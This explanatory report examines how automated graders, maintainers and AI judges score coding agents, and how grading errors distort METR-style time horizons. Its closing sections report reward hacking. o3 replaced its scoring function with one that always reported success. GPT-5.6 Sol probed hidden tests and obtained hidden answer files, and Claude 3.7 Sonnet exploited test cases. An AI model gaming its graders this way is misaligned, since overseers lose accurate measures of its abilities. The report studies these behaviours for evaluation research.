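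The pass rate under the automated grader was on average 34.9 percentage points higher than the merge rate before this adjustment (standard error 2.2) and 24.2 points higher after it (standard error 2.7). These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the issues and that maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. Maintainers therefore accepted about 40% of the work that passed, a little under 60% of their acceptance rate for golden patches. LeadDev, a publication for software engineering managers, reports that before adjustment maintainers rejected between half and two-thirds of the passing work, depending on the model.

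The confidence intervals leave out the uncertainty in the 68% acceptance rate, which comes from reviews of 47 human-written golden patches. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between 16 and 30 points. This uncertainty considerably affects the estimated size of the gap but is too small to explain all of it.

It also varies between projects, from 18.3 points for scikit-learn and 23.3 for Sphinx to 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had a single reviewer, so these figures don't distinguish a strict project from a strict maintainer. Each maintainer saw an issue several times, solved by different models in successive waves. This repetition does not seem to have affected their decisions, as METR found that the acceptance rate changed by only 1.6 points per wave, with a standard error of 3.7.

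Many rejected changes were close to acceptable. METR tried a softer criterion, under which a change passes if the maintainer considers it at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the golden patches met this standard. Under it, the average unadjusted gap between test and maintainer pass rates fell from 34.9 to 23.8 percentage points, so about a third of that gap comes from changes that passed the tests and needed only a little more work.

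The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting work that had passed the tests. Some code was poor quality, meaning it was verbose or didn't follow the project's conventions. Some broke something elsewhere in the project, and some failed to solve the problem the user reported. The first reason is about style or upkeep, but in the other two cases the code did not work properly and the tests had missed it.

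Maintainers' reasons for rejecting code varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got much more work merged than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where its code passed the tests without solving the problem. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on more issues than 3.7 Sonnet, but much of the additional work failed on code quality alone, and its merge rate was hardly higher. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Anthropic models. Yet GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on almost the same number of issues, 61 and 60.

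The study measures how often an agent's first submission is good enough to merge, and METR does not conclude from it that the models were unable to write mergeable code. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments from a maintainer and submits a corrected version. An agent told to reuse an existing function could often do so in minutes, so a team that lets its agents revise their work should expect more of it to be mergeable. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the rejections, and all five models ran in a single scaffold, in which models tended to score lower than their developers reported.

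The golden patches in this study were also small, altering about 17 lines of code on average, compared with more than 500 in the pilot. Longer changes give a reviewer more to object to, which may be part of the reason that nothing in the pilot was mergeable. METR cautions against comparing the two studies directly because they also had different reviewers and rules on testing.

### Time horizons under the two criteria

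METR also fitted time horizons to both sets of verdicts. For the human times, it used the SWE-bench annotators' estimates, which are ranges such as 15 minutes to an hour. It took the geometric mean of each range, which is 30 minutes in this example.

| Model | 50% horizon by tests | 50% horizon by maintainers | Ratio of the rounded figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 |
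| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes | 6 |

METR describes the difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as roughly sevenfold, while the rounded figures give about sixfold. No single conversion factor would work for all five models. Each model in the table has a longer horizon than the one above it when tests grade the work, but the ranking changes when maintainers do. Claude 3.7 Sonnet moves up to second place, and GPT-5 falls from second place to last, tied with a model released more than a year earlier.

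The horizons in the maintainers' column are much less certain than those in the other column. The four newer models passed the tests on between 54% and 66% of the issues, so their success rates cross 50% at task lengths that are common in the benchmark. No model came close to a 50% success rate under review. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on about two-thirds of the issues, and if maintainers accepted at most half of its passing work, as LeadDev's range suggests, they would have merged no more than a third of its attempts. The horizons under review are therefore extrapolations to shorter tasks, and METR warns that the benchmark's narrow range of task lengths makes such estimates less stable.

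All five horizons based on the maintainers' decisions also fall between 2 and 8 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian's curve is nearly flat, so small differences in merge rate can change the horizon a lot. Claude Opus 4 had about the same merge rate as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but its fitted horizon is a third shorter. The order of the models in the middle of the maintainers' column probably means little, although GPT-5's low rank is consistent with the complaints about its code quality.

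Two other choices probably make the drop look larger. The curves use individual accept-or-reject decisions, and METR mentions no golden-baseline adjustment for them, so models lose credit for the kind of rejection that a third of the golden patches also received. METR also used the same human times under both criteria, which leaves out any extra time a person needs to make a change mergeable. The maintainers had estimated how long a proper version of each change would take them, but METR did not use those estimates to calculate the horizons.

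For these models and this benchmark, time horizons were several times longer when the work was graded by tests than when it was graded by maintainers. METR considers this difference in level its most robust finding about horizons, and only large errors in the fits would remove it, though the individual ratios in the table could easily be off by a factor of two.

### Whether the gap is growing

Tests would also exaggerate the rate of progress if the gap between the test pass rate and the merge rate were widening. METR fitted straight lines to the adjusted scores and estimated that the gap grew by 9.6 percentage points a year, with a standard error of 5.5. That growth is significant at the 10% level but not at the customary 5%.

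Even taken at face value, this does not mean that maintainers accepted a shrinking share of the work that passed the tests. METR's adjusted and unadjusted figures together imply that the test pass rate rose by about 28 points a year and the adjusted merge rate by about 18. If maintainers had accepted the same share of passing work from every model, the gap would still have widened, because a fixed share of a rising rate rises by fewer points, in this case about 16 a year. Relative to their averages, the two rates grew at about the same pace, so the result gives no reason to expect different doubling times.

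The difference also depends on which models are included. It shrinks to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, if the comparison includes only models that held the benchmark record when they came out. This restriction excludes GPT-5, a late model whose low merge rate pulls down the end of the maintainers' line. Results also differ between projects.

| Models and projects included | Points per year by which the merge rate rose more slowly | Standard error |
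|---|---|---|
| All models, all projects | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| Record-setting models only | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| scikit-learn only | −12.1 | 10.0 |
| Sphinx only | 21.4 | 7.6 |
| pytest only | 23.7 | 10.5 |

The result reverses for scikit-learn, where the merge rate rose faster than the pass rate, though the estimate is noisy. Scikit-learn is also the only project with two reviewers.

METR says that it cannot draw confident conclusions about the rate of improvement from its time horizon estimates. Its 95% interval for the difference between the doubling times under tests and under reviewers runs from 158 months shorter under tests to 2 months longer, which is compatible with a large difference or none.

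Entropic Thoughts' blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* concludes from the five models' merge rates, without using the test results, that models had not improved at programming for over a year. It compares three descriptions of the merge rates: a gently rising line, a single step up around the end of 2024 with no other change, and a constant rate. It fits each description to four of the models, uses it to predict the fifth, and repeats this until each model has been left out once. The constant rate predicted best, with an average squared error of 0.0100, compared with 0.0117 for the step and 0.0129 for the line.

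Five data points cannot support that conclusion. Those errors correspond to typical misses of about 11.4, 10.8 and 10 percentage points, so the best and worst descriptions differ by less than 1.5 points. With so few data points, a plain average often predicts best even when the underlying rate is rising, because it has fewer parameters to estimate. The best-scoring description also leaves out the jump from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which METR reports as large and the post considers likely. The exercise does show that METR's merge rates contain no clear evidence of a rise during 2025, when the models' test results improved. According to the post, nobody had measured merge rates as carefully for models newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

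### Comparisons with 2026 models

The closest work on newer models comes from companies that build benchmarks, and they have largely replaced the maintainer with written criteria and AI judges. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, cites METR's experiments as a reason for creating its own benchmark. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark's 150 tasks, which come from 36 open-source projects. The projects' maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task and wrote down what a mergeable solution would need. A solution scores zero if it fails any "blocker", a criterion that a maintainer would insist on before merging. Tests check some criteria, and a language model checks others.

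One task asks for a function through which a program should print all its warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly used the new function for the first line of a long warning and sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, so a test that compared the program's output would have passed the code. But if someone later changes where the function sends warnings, only the first line of these warnings will go to the new place, and the maintainer considered this a reason not to merge the code.

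Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest in June 2026, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. These scores are weighted averages over many criteria, not merge rates. Lu and colleagues do not report how the same solutions score under tests alone, so we can't tell how much of the difficulty comes from the maintainers' criteria and how much from the tasks. Cognition has since revised the benchmark twice, and its leaderboard now shows version 2.0, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

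Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* grades the same work in two ways. Snorkel AI, which supplies data for training and testing AI, took 100 tasks from recent changes to 12 open-source projects. A "basic" solve passes the tests, some of which an AI agent writes to suit the particular solution. A "tasteful" solve must also satisfy a rubric for the task, be less than twice as long as the expert's solution, and get adequate marks from AI judges for general quality and fit with the project's conventions. The threshold for those marks is low, and the researcher Henry Ehrenberg, quoted in *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026), compares it to requiring anything better than a D on an A-to-F scale.

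The last column below, calculated from Snorkel AI's figures, shows the share of basic solves that also count as tasteful. This is the closest figure to the share of passing work that METR's maintainers accepted.

| Model | Basic | Tasteful | Tasteful as a share of basic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 41.1% | 16.8% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.6% | 29.5% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.7% | 34.7% | 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.0% | 36.8% | 61% |
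| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.8% | 18.1% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 30.5% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.1% | 34.7% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.8% | 39.3% | 64% |

Judges reject more than a third of the work that passes the tests, even among the newest models here. If they accepted 64% of passing work at every task length, the invented agent with a 60-minute horizon under tests would have a horizon of about 14 minutes. If they accepted 39%, it would have no horizon. The criterion also affects how much a new release seems to improve. Ehrenberg (2026) points out in *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* that the basic rate rose by 40% from Claude Opus 4.8 to Claude Opus 5, but the tasteful rate rose by only 14%. Opus 5 had a clear lead on tests but tied for first place on quality with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each of the three had 33 tasteful solves, but only 13 of those tasks were the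 same for all three.

Over several releases, however, the share rose from about 40% to more than 60% for both OpenAI and Anthropic, though not with every release. It also rose for xAI, from 46% for Grok 4.5 to 55% for Grok 4.7. If maintainers agreed with these judges, time horizons under review would have grown faster in 2026 than those under tests, the opposite of what METR's 2025 trend seemed to suggest.

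The judges' verdicts may not closely match those of maintainers. In *Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7*, the programmer Dan Luu examined the first version of the benchmark, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its only judge. He had the same judge grade the same solutions ten more times, and its verdict on whether a solution was tasteful differed from the official one in 23% of cases. When he used GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge instead, the number of solutions rated tasteful fell by more than half for both models he checked.

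The length limit also gives odd results. On one task, the expert changed a single line. Claude Opus 4.7 made what looks like the same change but spread it over several lines for readability, and the benchmark marked it as not tasteful. Luu doubts that any programmer he has worked with would reject the change for using more lines.

Snorkel AI has since replaced the single judge with two, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and averages their scores. Ehrenberg reports that repeated grades for the same solution now agree more often and that scores fell by about 4% on average. He also reports that Snorkel AI checked the judges against human experts, but unlike METR's maintainers, those experts did not decide whether to merge each solution. If changing the judge can halve the number of solutions rated tasteful, the 64% for Claude Opus 5.5 is a poor estimate of what maintainers would accept. The rise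 across releases is more reliable because the same two judges scored every model, but it could partly reflect models learning to write in a style that AI judges score highly.

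## Audits of automated graders: wrong passes, wrong failures and unclear instructions

Some of the passing code that METR's maintainers rejected did not solve the reported problem. By the benchmark's own standard, the automated grader was wrong to pass this code, regardless of its style. Auditors, who may be engineers or AI agents, look for such mistakes and for good work that the tests reject. They compare a task's instructions with its tests and reference solution, and some also run new tests on work that agents have already submitted.

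Many of the coding tasks that auditors have examined, including all 500 in SWE-bench Verified, come from real changes to open-source projects. Their hidden tests include the ones that a programmer submitted with the original change.

The programmer wrote those tests to check one change, so the tests can rely on names and design choices that appear only in that change. The benchmark then applies them to every solution. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026), bug reports and pull requests also develop through long exchanges between maintainers and contributors, so the report, the merged code and the tests do not always match.

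### Three tasks with faulty grading

Tests can check too little. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that asks for a cache, a store of recent results, in the open-source program flipt. One new function should save data to the cache and another should fetch it, but the hidden tests only cover what happens when something goes wrong. An agent could pass with a saving function that does nothing and a fetching function that always returns "false".

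Tests can also depend on details that the instructions never state. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. A user asks for type information to appear in the diagrams that pylint draws. The original programmer put part of the work into a new function called "get_annotation", which the user never mentions, and the tests load that function by name. Many valid solutions therefore fail with an error before the tests examine any diagrams. In another example, from the mathematics library SymPy, the original pull request fixed three bugs but the instructions describe only one, so models often fix that bug correctly and fail the tests for the other two.

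Other instructions have more than one reasonable reading. In one task from vuls, a program that scans computers for security weaknesses, the agent has to list the applications on a Mac. One hidden test includes an application in a folder called "Sample.app" whose proper name the program can't read. Some agents used the folder's full name, since the instructions were to preserve names exactly. The test accepts only "Sample", because the original programmer had removed the ending. Dan and colleagues added a few words saying that the ending should be removed, and all five systems in their comparison then solved the task, which no agent had solved before.

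### How many SWE-bench tasks are flawed

Epoch AI's first estimate of the share of flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified was fairly low, at 5% to 10% (Brand and Denain, 2025, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*). Brand and Denain found 85 tasks that none of the five best submissions on the public leaderboard had solved, and inspected 40 of them. Fourteen had unclear instructions or tests that were too restrictive. If the other unsolved tasks are flawed at the same rate, about 6% of the benchmark is flawed. Extending that rate to tasks that only one or two of the submissions solved raises the estimate to 10%.

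OpenAI reported a higher figure in February 2026, when it found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it audited. Its model o3 had not solved these tasks consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked any problem they raised. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced details of the original code, and in 18.8% they checked functions that the instructions left out. Another 5.1% had other problems.

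That makes 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, even if all 362 tasks that OpenAI did not audit are sound. By OpenAI's standard, Brand and Denain's upper estimate was therefore too low, even though they had judged tasks strictly to get an upper bound. Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, now has the label "Flawed". Both audits focused on tasks that models fail, where wrong failures are easiest to find, so they reveal little about wrong passes.

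If those 82 tasks were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which would fit such a ceiling. But a model that has seen the original fix during training can pass a test that nobody could pass from the instructions alone. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them needs a parameter called "edit_only", which the instructions do not explicitly specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that the real project had added such a parameter around that version. On tasks like this, a newer model can score higher by remembering more, without being better at programming.

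OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores for both reasons and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks, 731 of them public. Five months later it withdrew the recommendation. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the public tasks as suspect. AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of these broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken. The two reviews differed most over tests that check too little, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4% of the public tasks and the agents in 4.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter hadn't flagged.

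Dan and colleagues, at Scale AI and Reflection AI, then repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. That is two-thirds of the benchmark, but many of the repairs did not correct a wrong verdict. For 223 tasks, the only specific change was to the grading files, often so that the grader would run the relevant tests instead of the whole project's. In another 141, the tests required something the instructions had left out. The team gave each revised instruction to an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its solution, and kept the revision only if that engineer's code passed the hidden tests.

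Claude Opus 5 solved all but four of the 642 remaining tasks (99.4%). Making the tasks fair can therefore eliminate nearly all of a strong model's failures on such a benchmark, though the team also dropped the tasks it couldn't easily repair.

### Work that passes but is wrong

A score of 99.4% shows that the tasks are solvable, but some of the passing solutions may still be wrong. Dan and colleagues' engineers discarded 33 tasks whose tests checked too little and added one check to another task, but they did not write new tests.

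Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, looked for wrong passes directly. They collected 4,487 passing attempts by recent models on five coding benchmarks. An AI agent compared the code from each attempt with the instructions and wrote new tests for any requirement that seemed to be missing. A new test counted only if the reference solution passed it. When the submitted code failed a new test, a second AI agent decided whether the instructions required the tested behavior. Yao and colleagues rejected 34.4% of the passing attempts.

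| Benchmark | Passing attempts | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (original version) | 751 | 29.2% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% |

In one DeepSWE task, the agent had to let users of a small programming language overwrite selected positions in a list, for example by filling it in backwards. The submitted code worked when the new values came from another list, but if a user assigned a list to its own reverse, the code overwrote values it still had to read, so 1, 2, 3 became 1, 2, 1 instead of 3, 2, 1. The official tests only used separate lists, so they did not catch this error. The error is real, but a user might not run into it for years.

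The rejection rates depend heavily on how the auditor reads the instructions. Yao and colleagues also tried auditing only a few attempts per task and running the resulting tests on the rest. On three benchmarks, this approach rejected 1,863 attempts. Their full method rejected 1,265, including only about half of those 1,863. They attribute the disagreement mainly to unclear requirements in the instructions. The 43.5% for DeepSWE shows that wrong passes are common there, but the exact rate is therefore uncertain.

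Other researchers add tests to a benchmark before they see any attempts. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier project, UTBoost, which found that agents had passed 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified with incorrect code. Correcting those verdicts changed 24% of the top 50 places on the leaderboard. This approach catches fewer errors on newer benchmarks. When Yao and colleagues ran a similar tool, SWE-ABS, on the same attempts, it caught about a tenth of those their own method had rejected, because its tests had to cover in advance every mistake an agent might make.

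Even a perfect audit of this kind would show only whether code does what the instructions require, not whether the people who asked for it would accept it. Yao and colleagues rejected 7.6% of passing work on SWE-bench Verified, whereas METR's maintainers rejected about 60% of the passing work they reviewed from three of its projects. The models were different, and the maintainers' figure includes rejections that human-written code would also have received. Even so, the difference suggests that repairing the tests would remove only a small part of the disagreement between tests and reviewers.

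### Terminal, web and office tasks

Graders outside SWE-bench have similar faults. Zhu and colleagues set two conditions for a sound benchmark. An agent should be able to solve a task only if it has the ability the task is meant to test, and the grader should report success only if the agent has solved the task. They turned these conditions into a checklist and applied it to ten widely used benchmarks. Seven failed the first condition and seven failed the second.

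τ-bench, which simulates customer service, had one of the largest errors. In 38% of its airline tasks the customer asks for something that the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the correct result is an unchanged database. An agent that does nothing passes all of these tasks. Its 38% success rate beat the 35% of an agent built on GPT-4o. Zhu and colleagues found errors in both directions elsewhere:

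| Benchmark | What went wrong | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench (graphics-processor code) | Tests varied the numbers in the input but not its shape or layout | About 31 points too high |
| CVE-Bench (attacks on websites) | Grader looked for a command in a log without checking that it had run | 32.5 points too high |
| WebArena (web browsing) | Answers padded with irrelevant text, and some empty answers, passed | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
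| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites had changed, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low |

Later benchmarks still have these problems. *Veritas* (2026) tested official graders by feeding them deliberately faulty results. In τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, the graders for 57 of 146 tasks accepted some of these results. For 24 of those tasks, comparing the database before and after did not even detect that the agent had done nothing.

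*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 recorded failures on web, office and desktop tasks. Two language models judged every attempt from its screenshots and actions, and two groups of people independently reviewed 104 of the attempts, including every one on which the models disagreed. The recorded verdict was wrong in 15.3% of cases (95% interval: 10.4% to 22.0%). In 10.7% of cases the agent had succeeded but the grader missed it, and in 4.7% the task was broken, as with an OSWorld task that required the battery level of a virtual machine that has no battery.

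The error rate varied with the type of grader. On WebArena, which often compares text answers, 5 of 23 recorded failures were actually successes. On WorkArena, where agents fill in forms and records in office software and the grader checks the resulting database entries, Dong and colleagues found no errors in 24 recorded failures. A true error rate of 10% would produce that result about one time in twelve. They did not examine recorded successes, so their figures can only reveal errors that make scores too low.

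Terminal-Bench, in which agents work through a command line, has been repaired in the most detail. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) combined users' complaints, records of agents' attempts and reviews by AI agents, and left the final decisions to the benchmark's maintainers. They found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, although its designers had reviewed it extensively before release. Some tasks had more than one defect. In 57% of the defective tasks, the instructions and the grader did not match. One task was to speed up a database query, but the grader also required the database file to stay identical byte for byte, which the instructions did not mention. In 43%, something outside the task had changed since release, such as a software package or a website. In 29%, the limits on memory, disk space or time were too tight.

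Buchanan and colleagues then ran 19 agents on the old and repaired versions. Scores moved by up to 12 percentage points and some agents moved three places in the ranking, but the overall order hardly changed (rank correlation 0.958). Most of the change came from five tasks, whose pass rates rose from at most 15% to over 50%. Agents had often solved these tasks in the old version too, but were marked as failing.

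Time limits also affect which attempts count as failures. More than half of the failed attempts on the repaired version ran out of time. Under the standard limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's scaffold than in a simpler one, and most of that difference disappeared when the agents had up to 32 times as long. With the simpler scaffold, the agent could do the work but was too slow to finish within the standard limit. This matters because a time horizon isn't supposed to depend on how long the agent takes.

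Wrong passes on Terminal-Bench have had less attention. *VerifierBench* (2026) lists 35 Terminal-Bench tasks in which the program that reads the test results counted skipped tests as passed. *Veritas* found that the graders for 6 of 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0 accepted a corrupted result.

The broadest survey, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), relied almost entirely on an AI auditor to check 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The auditor reported major flaws in 25.7% of the tasks, ranging from 13% in mathematics and 14% in coding to 42% in safety. When people checked 56 of the major findings, they fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%. Dropping the tasks with reported flaws raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. Part of that rise would occur even if the auditor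 were wrong, provided the dropped tasks were harder than average.

### How grading errors change a time horizon

Wrong passes lengthen a time horizon and wrong failures shorten it, but the size of the effect depends on the required success rate. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 10 hours and an 80% horizon of 2 hours (b = 0.86 in METR's curve). Now suppose that 10% of tasks longer than 30 minutes are impossible because their tests reject every reasonable solution.

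To succeed on half of all long tasks, the agent has to solve 56% of the sound ones. It can do this for tasks up to 7.7 hours long, so its 50% horizon is 23% shorter. That error is small compared with the uncertainty in real estimates. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR's 95% interval runs from about half the estimate to more than twice it. But to succeed on 80% of all long tasks, the agent has to solve 89% of the sound ones, and its 80% horizon drops from two hours to 53 minutes.

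| Impossible share of tasks over 30 minutes | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 hours | 2 hours |
| 5% | 8.8 hours | 1 hour 26 minutes |
| 10% | 7.7 hours | 53 minutes |
| 20% | 5.5 hours | 30 minutes |

If 20% of the long tasks are impossible, the 80% horizon cannot exceed 30 minutes. A successor with ten times the underlying horizon would have a 50% horizon of 55 hours, but its 80% horizon would still be 30 minutes. For the same reason, nobody could measure a long 99% horizon with a task collection if more than 1% of its long tasks are broken. These figures are the points where the success rate itself crosses 50% or 80%, and METR's fitted curve would give somewhat different numbers.

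Wrong passes, by contrast, raise the 50% horizon proportionally more than the 80% horizon. If the tests pass 10% of the work that should fail, the 50% horizon rises from 10 hours to 13, but the 80% horizon rises only from 2 hours to 2.3, because an agent that succeeds 80% of the time has few failures for the grader to miss. Correcting for wrong passes at the rate Yao and colleagues found on SWE-bench Verified would shorten a measured 10-hour horizon to 8.3 hours, and correcting at their rate for SWE-Bench Pro would shorten it to 3.6 hours. Both figures assume the same error rate at every task length.

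That assumption is probably false, and the effect on the trend depends on which kind of error becomes more common as tasks get longer. Of the 28 tasks that Buchanan and colleagues repaired, 19 were in the hardest category. The repairs made little difference to the scores of agents that rarely solve hard tasks, and the two weakest agents lost a little accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 gained far more than the average agent. Wrong failures on hard tasks therefore lower the strongest models' scores most and make progress look slower than it is. But Yao and colleagues found the highest rates of wrong passes on DeepSWE and SWE-Marathon, which both consist of long tasks. If long tasks are more likely to have incomplete tests, wrong passes would make progress look faster than it is. None of these audits measured both kinds of error by task length, so the net effect on the doubling time is unknown.

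### Task repairs in Time Horizon 1.1

METR found similar problems in its own collection, which led it to remove some tasks and repair others in Time Horizon 1.1. It dropped 15 of the original 170 tasks and changed 53. Of those 53, 27 got a new definition, 13 a new estimate of human time, and 13 both. METR therefore removed or redefined 55 tasks, or about a third, close to the share that Buchanan and colleagues found defective in Terminal-Bench.

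| Model | Old 50% horizon | New 50% horizon | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 minutes | 101 minutes | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
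| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

All the new estimates in this table lie within the old 95% intervals, except the one for the November 2023 version of GPT-4, which is just below its old interval. As on Terminal-Bench, results fell for the weakest models and rose for the strongest. Repairs to hard tasks would produce this pattern, but so would the tasks that METR added at the same time, which it thinks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. METR does not estimate the effect of the repairs separately.

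METR also moved to new evaluation software. On the old tasks, the measured horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes with the switch, and that of GPT-4o fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes. These differences are as large as most of those in the table. Some of this is random variation between runs, and when METR ran three models on the new tasks, their horizons were nearly the same with both sets of software.

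Any remaining broken tasks will matter more as models improve, because a model that solves nearly every sound task fails mainly on broken ones. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the three months to February, describes the enlarged collection as already nearly saturated. METR could isolate the effect of the repairs by scoring the same models on the old and new versions of the 40 redefined tasks, keeping the rest of the collection unchanged.

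## Whether cheating counts as success, failure or missing data

Most of the wrong passes in the audits above occurred because weak tests accepted work that only looked complete. An agent can also pass by bypassing the task, which many researchers call reward hacking. When such cases were rare, the rule for scoring them made little difference to time horizons, but in June 2026 the choice of rule changed the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by a factor of more than 20.

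### How METR defines and finds cheating

In its summary of that evaluation, METR (2026) counts a run as cheating if the agent improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol used its interim submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it obtained hidden source code that stated the expected answer.

The final result often looks the same whether or not the agent cheated, so METR's reviewers have to check the records of runs that its automated and manual searches flag. Under METR's standard rule, a cheating attempt counts as a failure.

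Reviewers also have to decide how far an agent must go before its run counts as cheating. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of 20 very long software tasks, used a language model to help give each of 1,300 recorded attempts a suspicion score between 0 and 1. Honest engineering scores near 0. A first step toward an exploit, such as probing the grading program or reading a solution file, scores about 0.3. A score of 0.85 or higher means the submitted work deliberately bypasses the grader. An agent that probes the grader and then writes its own solution would pass under a high threshold for cheating but fail under a low one.

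### Earlier models

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, the suite that supplies most of METR's longer tasks. In one case described in that post, o3 replaced the function that scored its work with one that always reported success. If the cheating on HCAST had been spread evenly across task lengths, counting it as success would have raised the success rate by at most 0.7 percentage points and the 50% horizon by about 3%.

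*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, notes that METR had also seen a model from outside OpenAI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, exploit test cases. Even so, when METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a successor to GPT-5, in November 2025, its summary gave a single time horizon estimate of 2 hours and 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes.

The choice of rule mattered more for GPT-5.4, which METR added to its chart in April 2026. An AI-generated news article credited to Smith reports a time horizon of about 5.7 hours when cheating counts as failure and 13 hours when it counts as success. These figures are somewhat uncertain, because the article relies on an observer's account of METR's results and wrongly describes the time horizon as how long a model can work by itself. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, so if the figures are right, GPT-5.4 was well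 behind it under the standard rule and slightly ahead under the lenient one. A fair comparison under the lenient rule would also have to count any cheating by Claude Opus 4.6 as success.

### The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR access to the model and its unedited written reasoning. METR began testing the model on the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in the same simple scaffold. METR then calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways.

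| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop them from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

For a person working eight hours a day, 11,400 hours is more than five years of work.

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement of the model's abilities. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. From these, it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models at software and research, and therefore did not expect the model to fully automate AI research. OpenAI had to approve the summary before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

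GPT-5.6 Sol's ranking also depends on how cheating is counted. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the 11.3-hour figure roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Anthropic's Claude Mythos, whose preview version had a horizon of at least 16 hours. At 270 hours, Sol would be far ahead of both. METR publishes horizons on its running chart only when it is confident in them. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the last update logged in the chart's data as of October 6 was from May 8, before the Sol evaluation.

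### Why the three estimates are so far apart

Very few tasks determine the upper end of the curve. Only five of the 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. At six attempts per task, they account for 30 of nearly 1,400 runs. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours on this suite unreliable. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating heavily affected these long tasks, and when METR dropped the cheating attempts, it had no data left for several of the most informative ones.

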